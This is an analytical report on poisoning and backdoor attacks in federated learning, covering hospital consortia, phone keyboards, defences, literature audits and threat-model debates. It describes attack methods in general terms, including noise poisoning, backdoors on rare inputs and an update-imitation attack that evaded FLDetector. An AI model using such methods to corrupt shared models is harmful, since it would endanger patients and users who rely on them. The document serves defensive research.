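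The UK–US prize challenges on privacy technology allowed for a wider range of attackers. In the banking track, entrants designed systems to detect suspicious payments using data from the payment network Swift and up to ten groups of banks. The PETs Prize Challenges' *Financial Crime Prevention Technical Brief* (2022) describes the member organisations as trustworthy but asks entrants to consider malicious participants, because outsiders might compromise one or more banks.

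The brief focused mainly on attacks on privacy, though, and the organisers did not test poisoning. According to *Data Pipeline Challenges of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, the training data contained no poisoned records and entrants did not have to withstand malicious updates. The final stage used red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses, but their task was to break its privacy protections.

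Dekoninck and Dimitrov (2023), members of a winning red team, report in *The Role of Red Teaming in PETs* that they significantly compromised every system they evaluated, although all had reached the final stage. They found that some designers had misunderstood the requirements or how the parties interacted. This is a reason not to assume that a well-reviewed design is safe against untested attacks, though it is not evidence about poisoning.

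Swift has since run its own experiments with banks, and it names ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo among the participants. Broker News' *Swift and ANZ collaborate on AI fraud detection initiative* reports that the shared model was twice as good at identifying known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data. The experiment is weak evidence about how insiders would behave in a live system, because it used synthetic data from 10 million test transactions and nobody could have profited from hiding a real fraud.

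At least one medical project, FLUTE, plans for dishonest members. Its *Requirements Federated Learning and mUlti-party computation Techniques for prostatE cancer* describes a platform for training across hospitals. One of its threat models assumes that at least 80% of the parties are honest, which would allow two malicious parties out of ten. Planning for that share is a reasonable precaution in a small consortium, though it would be far-fetched for Gboard.

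### A hospital with faulty labels

The clearest real case of a harmful participant seems to have been an accident. The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) project trained a model to outline brain tumours on scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) reports that one participant, Site 48, had supplied scans with wrongly drawn outlines.

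The project's engineers monitored the shared model's accuracy during training and so could find and correct errors that greatly affected it. They discovered subtler problems only after training, by looking for sites where the finished model scored unusually badly. The scores at Site 48 were well below average throughout training and did not improve steadily. The scores across all sites showed no sign that the faulty data had harmed the shared model.

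This is encouraging, but a site of average size would have held only about 1.4% of the data. Pati and colleagues also don't report training a model without Site 48, which would have been the best way to measure the site's effect. The low scores may partly reflect wrong tumour outlines in the site's test data, since a correct outline from the model would score lower when compared with a wrong one.

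A deliberate attacker would probably have been harder to find. Site 48 stood out because the model did badly on its data, but an insider could keep the test data clean or report false scores. A backdoor would hardly change the average score either. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, which tested tumour-outlining models at 32 institutions, found that they did well on average but failed on particular data. A provider that sees a failure at one hospital therefore can't assume it was deliberate.

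NIST warns that a malicious participant is often indistinguishable from an honest one with poor data. A consortium that automatically expelled members with unusual updates might lose an honest hospital whose patients or scanners differ from the rest.

### Experiments with one malicious organisation

The best recent test of a single malicious hospital gives a very different result from the 2022 simulation with 50 organisations. In *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* (2026), Raggio, Bucher and colleagues trained a model on data from four medical centres, A to D, to convert brain MRI scans into synthetic CT scans. Doctors can use these to plan radiotherapy without giving patients a real CT scan. All four centres took part in each of the 20 training rounds.

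The researchers poisoned one centre at a time by blending random noise into its images, then tested the final model on patients from a fifth centre. They measured the average error in Hounsfield units, the brightness scale of CT scans, on which water is 0 and air is about −1,000. Without poisoning, the error was 107 under plain averaging and 109 when the server took the median of each parameter.

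| Poisoned centre | Share of training centres' patients | Plain averaging, 10% noise | Plain averaging, 100% noise | Median, 10% noise | Median, 100% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19% | 111 | 192 | 111 | 115 |
| B | 18% | 104 | 223 | 108 | 111 |
| C | 27% | 119 | 624 | 109 | 124 |
| D | 37% | 121 | 787 | 109 | 131 |

Poisoned data alone was enough to ruin the model under plain averaging. The two centres with the most patients did the most damage, which Raggio and colleagues attribute to the amount of data those centres contributed. Using the median instead prevented a collapse, but the highest noise level still did some harm.

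Weak noise had a much smaller effect, and the error was slightly lower with 10% noise at centre B than with no poisoning. The researchers suggest that noise this weak may be indistinguishable from ordinary differences between scanners. They worry that a small, consistent error could pass routine checks and affect the calculated radiation dose. Their experiment doesn't show that an attacker could cause a dangerous error this way, since random noise is a crude attack and they did not calculate doses. But an insider who chose the changes carefully might do more harm with equally small ones.

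Experiments with backdoors and model poisoning also suggest that consortia need more than plain averaging. *Secure yet fragile* reports backdoor success rates of up to 100% on medical images under plain averaging. A method somewhat like MELLODDY's, which keeps part of the model private to each client, stopped the backdoor completely on one dataset but remained highly vulnerable on another, so MELLODDY's private final layers may not have been a reliable defence.

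Stronger defences can work, but some are much more effective than others. *Defending the Edge* (2025) simulated ten organisations that all took part in every round. When their data were similar, a backdoor succeeded more than 60% of the time against one existing defence, FoolsGold, but 2.4% of the time against another, RLR. The paper's own method, FeRA, reduced the rate to 0.9%, or 1.9% when the organisations' data differed, and barely affected ordinary accuracy. Mouri and colleagues tested their attack using shopping records, with 1 to 30% of organisations malicious, and only FLTrust consistently stopped it. A consortium could probably use FLTrust more easily than a phone company could, because FLTrust needs a small trusted dataset and the consortium's members might agree on one.

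Small consortia have fewer defenses to choose from. Raggio and colleagues could not use Krum because it requires more than four participants. They recommend both the median and secure aggregation, but they tested the two separately. In their tests, secure aggregation stopped the server from identifying patients in the training data. Combining the two is difficult because secure aggregation hides the individual updates that a median requires. Hospitals that want both would need a more complex cryptographic protocol or protected hardware. Otherwise, they have to choose between protecting patient data from the server and protecting the model from a malicious member.

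## Surveys, incident records and audits of the research literature

Most of the evidence on poisoning comes from simulations, so it depends on what researchers chose to simulate. Several teams have audited those choices. Surveys of practitioners and public reports of attacks could help check the simulations against practice, but so far they contain little about federated learning.

### What the audits counted

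In *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* (2022), Wainakh and colleagues searched for papers from 2016 to 2021 on attacks. They found 756 candidates and kept 48, 19 on poisoning and 29 on attacks on privacy. Khan and colleagues examined 50 papers on defences against poisoning.

| Choice | 48 attack papers | 50 defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, the simple digit-recognition test | 56% used it | About 30% used only this dataset |
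| Similar data on every client | Not counted | About 50% |
| Scale | 56% simulated 100 clients or fewer, and 27% gave no number | 24% tested the cross-device setting |
| Strength of the opponent | 21 papers tested no defence | About 40% tested only simple attacks |
| Slow training method | Not counted | About 40% |
| Accuracy for individual clients | Not counted | 4% reported it |

Khan and colleagues state in their abstract that 30% of papers used solely MNIST, but in the body they state that 30% used MNIST, without "solely". Fewer papers may therefore have relied on that dataset alone.

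The findings on scale matter most for federated learning on phones. In a simulation with 100 clients, a single malicious client is 1% of the population, which is 100 times the supposed maximum for model poisoning. Most of the 48 attack papers described their clients as individual users, but at most eight reported a population of more than 100. The rest either had too few clients to test a realistic share of malicious ones or didn't report enough information to tell.

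Wainakh and colleagues also report that every paper they examined had at least one questionable assumption or flaw in its evaluation. This is less serious than it sounds because their list of flaws includes results that are hard to reproduce, and 40 of the 48 papers had no public source code. Their percentages also combine poisoning with privacy attacks, and the share of malicious clients is often irrelevant to privacy attacks.

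More recent reviews make similar criticisms. *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) objects that researchers usually test a defence on its own against a few attacks, and rarely check whether one defence can handle both data and model poisoning. It introduces a common test bed with 15 attacks and 17 defences. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) adds that researchers use such different datasets, attack settings and measures that it is hard to compare methods or judge their practical relevance.

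### Whether the flaws exaggerate the threat

Some of these choices make attacks look stronger than they are, and others do the same for defences. Khan and colleagues measured several of these effects by repeating earlier experiments with one choice changed.

Poisoning does more damage under FedSGD, a slow training method in which each client computes only one gradient per round. In the usual method, FedAvg, each client takes many training steps per round. An earlier study used FedSGD on MNIST for 2,000 rounds, and an attack cut accuracy from 96% to 81%. With FedAvg and well-chosen settings, the model reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the same attack lowered accuracy only to 96%.

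Defences work better in tests that give every client similar data. An attack on a clothing-recognition model defended by trimmed mean left accuracy at 80% when clients' data differed moderately and 59% when they differed greatly. Without an attack, accuracy was 88% and 86% respectively. Real phones hold very different data, so many published defences may work less well on them than the papers suggest.

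Simple attacks also make a defence look more effective than it is. Random noise and reversed updates are easy to stop, and a stronger attack reduced the 59% to 51%. FLDetector, for example, predicts each client's next update from its past ones and removes clients that deviate too far. It caught every malicious client in some tests on MNIST and pictures of clothing. Khan and colleagues then designed an attack that kept each malicious update close to the prediction. When clients used FedAvg, FLDetector missed every malicious client on both datasets, even when only 5% of clients were malicious.

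The audit of defences is therefore a reason to distrust claims that a system is safe, as well as claims that it is in danger. However, the accuracy losses it reports do not predict what would happen on phones. In most of their tests, Khan and colleagues made 20% of clients malicious, for example 60 out of 300, and by default they let the attacker see the honest clients' updates. They chose 20% to keep their results comparable with earlier work, which is sensible when the aim is to find out why two experiments disagree.

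### The shares that recent attacks assume

Papers on new attacks still commonly assume that a high share of clients is malicious. The table lists attacks from 2025 and 2026 and compares the share each one assumes with the 0.01% ceiling for model poisoning.

| Attack | Year | Malicious share | Multiple of the 0.01% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neves (MIGO) | 2025 | 0.1% in the hardest test | 10 |
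| Zhu and colleagues (SPA) | 2025 | 1% | 100 |
| *DOPA* | 2025 | 1% | 100 |
| *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* | 2025 | 10 to 25% | 1,000 to 2,500 |
| PoisonedFL | 2025 | 16.7% in the main tests | Ceiling does not cover fake clients |
| Mouri and colleagues (XFED) | 2026 | 20% by default | 2,000 |
| Li and colleagues (RING) | 2026 | 20% of each round in initial tests | 2,000 |
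| Kaur and colleagues | 2026 | 25%, one client of four | Ceiling does not cover organisations |

These eight are not a random sample, but they show that the criticism has had only a partial effect. The three attacks with shares of 1% or less all plant backdoors. The untargeted attacks, PoisonedFL and XFED, used far higher shares in their main tests. This may be because backdoors are easier to plant, since honest clients do less to correct a backdoor on rare inputs.

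Researchers also make generous assumptions about what attackers know. Six of the eight model-poisoning attacks that Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe in detail use information about other clients' updates. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* calls access to honest clients' updates impractical, because an attacker who waits for the slowest phone may miss the deadline for sending its own update. Such attacks would not necessarily fail, though, because attackers can estimate honest updates from their own phones' data, as in projected gradient ascent.

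### What practitioners report

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, 201 of whom answered every question. About half had models in production. The researchers compared the answers with the assumptions in published attacks on machine learning of all kinds.

About 72% of participants reported that outsiders had no access to their training data, and about 7% said the data was public. An outsider might still poison a model through data that a company collects from public sources, such as websites. About 30% of participants used no public data, and at most 11% obtained between 10% and 30% of their training data from public sources. However, 13 of 16 poisoning papers assumed that the attacker could alter a share of the training data in that range. Grosse and colleagues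 conclude that researchers often assume attackers can do more than is realistic.

The mismatch is smaller than this comparison suggests. An attack that alters 20% of the training data could also work on a system that takes half its data from public sources, and up to 30% of participants used more than 30% public data. However, an attacker could rarely alter all the public data a company collects.

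The survey had no question about federated learning, so it doesn't show how many participants used it. Its main question also applies poorly to federated learning, because every client controls some of the training data by design, whereas a company that stores its data centrally can keep outsiders away from it. The survey therefore supports the general complaint about unrealistic assumptions, but it can't help estimate the malicious share of clients. Participants came mostly from Europe and North America, and the researchers recruited them through personal contacts, social media and online groups.

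Grosse and colleagues also asked participants how likely they would be to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers centred around 50, with a quarter below about 25 and a quarter above about 75. The researchers decided that the answers were not informative enough to analyse. Participants may have misunderstood the question or not known the answer.

### What a lack of reported attacks can show

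Wainakh and colleagues classified the 48 papers they reviewed by type of research and put none in the category for practical experience. Published accounts from Google, Apple and Meta don't describe any poisoning attempts. None of these sources contains a confirmed case of poisoning in a deployed federated system, but a thorough search of incident databases would be stronger evidence, because they might hold cases that researchers have missed. An earlier survey cited by Grosse and colleagues did record cases of poisoning in ordinary machine-learning systems.

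For an attack to become public, the operator usually has to notice the damage, trace it to an attacker and then disclose it. If the chances of these steps were 20%, 10% and 50%, only 1% of successful attacks would become public. If r is the chance that one attack becomes public, the chance that none of k attacks does is (1 − r)^k. The table applies this formula to three invented values of r.

| Chance that one attack becomes public | Chance of no reports after 10 attacks | Attacks needed for a 95% chance of at least one report |
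|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

Few companies run large federated systems, so hundreds of successful attacks seem very unlikely. But if each successful attack has a 1% chance or less of being reported, a lack of reports is almost as likely after several successful attacks as after none.

Small accuracy losses are especially hard to notice, because the operator can compare a new model only with its predecessor. Suppose the old model is 80% accurate, and the new one reaches 82% but would have reached 84% without an attack. The live test shows a 2-point improvement, so the operator releases the model.

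Users can report the results of a backdoor themselves, whether or not the company comments. If a popular keyboard began to suggest an insult after the name of a country, people would probably post pictures of it. The lack of well-known cases is therefore better evidence against crude backdoors on common phrases than against backdoors on rare phrases or attacks that slightly reduce accuracy. Even if outsiders saw the insult, they might not suspect an attack, since a model can also learn insults from what honest users type.

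A lack of reports also doesn't show why attacks are absent. Criminals may have found more profitable uses for hacked phones, or attestation and clipping may have stopped the attacks. If the defences are responsible, an operator would be wrong to treat the lack of reports as a reason to remove them.

### The case for realistic settings and cheap defences

Shejwalkar and colleagues, Khan and colleagues and *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* all argue that researchers should test attacks and defences under conditions closer to real deployments. Their strongest argument is that, as Grosse and colleagues put it, a defence makes economic sense only if it costs less than the damage it prevents, after allowing for how likely the attack is.

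Shejwalkar and colleagues found that Multi-Krum lowered accuracy on CIFAR10 by 0.4 points when nobody attacked. If an attack would otherwise lower accuracy by 5 points, and Multi-Krum prevented all of that loss, it would be worth using only if the chance of an attack exceeded 8% (0.4/5). Bulyan lowered accuracy by 5.5 points without an attack, so it would not be worthwhile even if the same attack were certain. Norm bounding caused no measurable loss, so it is easy to justify even when an attack is unlikely.

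FedRecover and FLDetector, two elaborate defences, are impractical on phones because they need a history for each client. Khan and colleagues examined FedRecover, which repairs a poisoned model by using every client's stored updates to estimate what honest training would have produced. It required about 200 gigabytes of storage for one MNIST model with 100 clients. In one comparison, it reached 76% accuracy, while retraining without the malicious clients for an equivalent number of rounds reached about 80%.

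*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* therefore recommends that operators test attacks on their own mix of clients and data before adopting a resource-intensive defence, and watch for sudden swings in accuracy during training. This is sensible, but monitoring accuracy would miss a backdoor that leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged.

This position is weaker because its supporters disagree about what is realistic, and the shares of malicious clients they use differ by up to a factor of 2,000. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the share for model poisoning at no more than 0.01%. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* calls 1 to 10% practical, and Khan and colleagues mostly use 20% for comparability.

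Their agreement on the general point is also less independent than it looks. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr worked on both the 2022 simulations and the audit of defences. Wainakh and colleagues took the example of 250 million compromised Gboard devices from the paper by Shejwalkar and colleagues. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* takes its figure on slow training methods from an earlier paper by Khan and colleagues. The arithmetic about very large populations is sound, but repeating it adds no new measurements of how many clients an attacker can control.

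### The case for worst-case analysis

The main argument for assuming a powerful attacker is that defenders cannot predict what attackers will do. A proof that training tolerates any behaviour by up to f clients still holds when somebody invents a new attack, whereas passing tests against known attacks gives no such guarantee, as the failure of FLDetector illustrates.

Deployments also vary, and their settings can change. Grosse and colleagues advise against security assessments that depend on settings an operator can easily alter, such as limits on how often outsiders can query a model. The same reasoning applies to federated learning, where a company might relax attestation to include people with older phones or launch a separate model for a small country. Either change could let an attacker control a larger share of the clients. Grosse and colleagues add that even if only a few companies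 match the conditions in academic papers, those companies still need protection.

However, a worst-case proof still requires one guess, about f, in place of many guesses about the attacker's methods, and a high f has drawbacks. For example, if an operator uses trimmed mean in a round of 6,500 phones and wants to tolerate a malicious share of 20%, the server has to drop the 1,300 highest and 1,300 lowest values for every parameter.

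Suppose that 1% of the phones, 65 in this round, contain a new word, and only their updates would raise a particular parameter. Their values are the highest, so the server discards all 65 and the model does not learn the word from them. If the operator instead planned for eight malicious phones, the server would drop eight values from each end and keep 57 of the 65. The cautious setting would exclude many honest users to stop an attack that would need a fifth of all phones.

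The guarantees also usually concern the model's average error, so they don't rule out a backdoor on rare inputs. For phones, a high value of f has significant drawbacks and is probably unnecessary, so a modest value combined with a limit on each client's influence seems a better choice. A small consortium has more reason to plan for 10 or 20% of its clients being malicious.

The argument that attacks keep improving is also sound, but it applies to some defences more than others. A better attack can defeat a detector by imitating honest updates, but it cannot make an update exceed a clipping limit that the server enforces. Researchers may still find ways to do more harm with updates of the same total size, as PoisonedFL did by keeping their direction constant, so the safe level of influence could be lower than current experiments suggest.

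Experiments that look for the smallest share of malicious clients at which an attack still works could settle much of this dispute. Grosse and colleagues recommend studying attacks that need few resources, because these threaten the most systems. A simulation needs 10,000 clients for one attacker to make up 0.01% of the population. That is feasible, since Khan and colleagues trained a language model with 342,477 clients, 0.01% of which is about 34.
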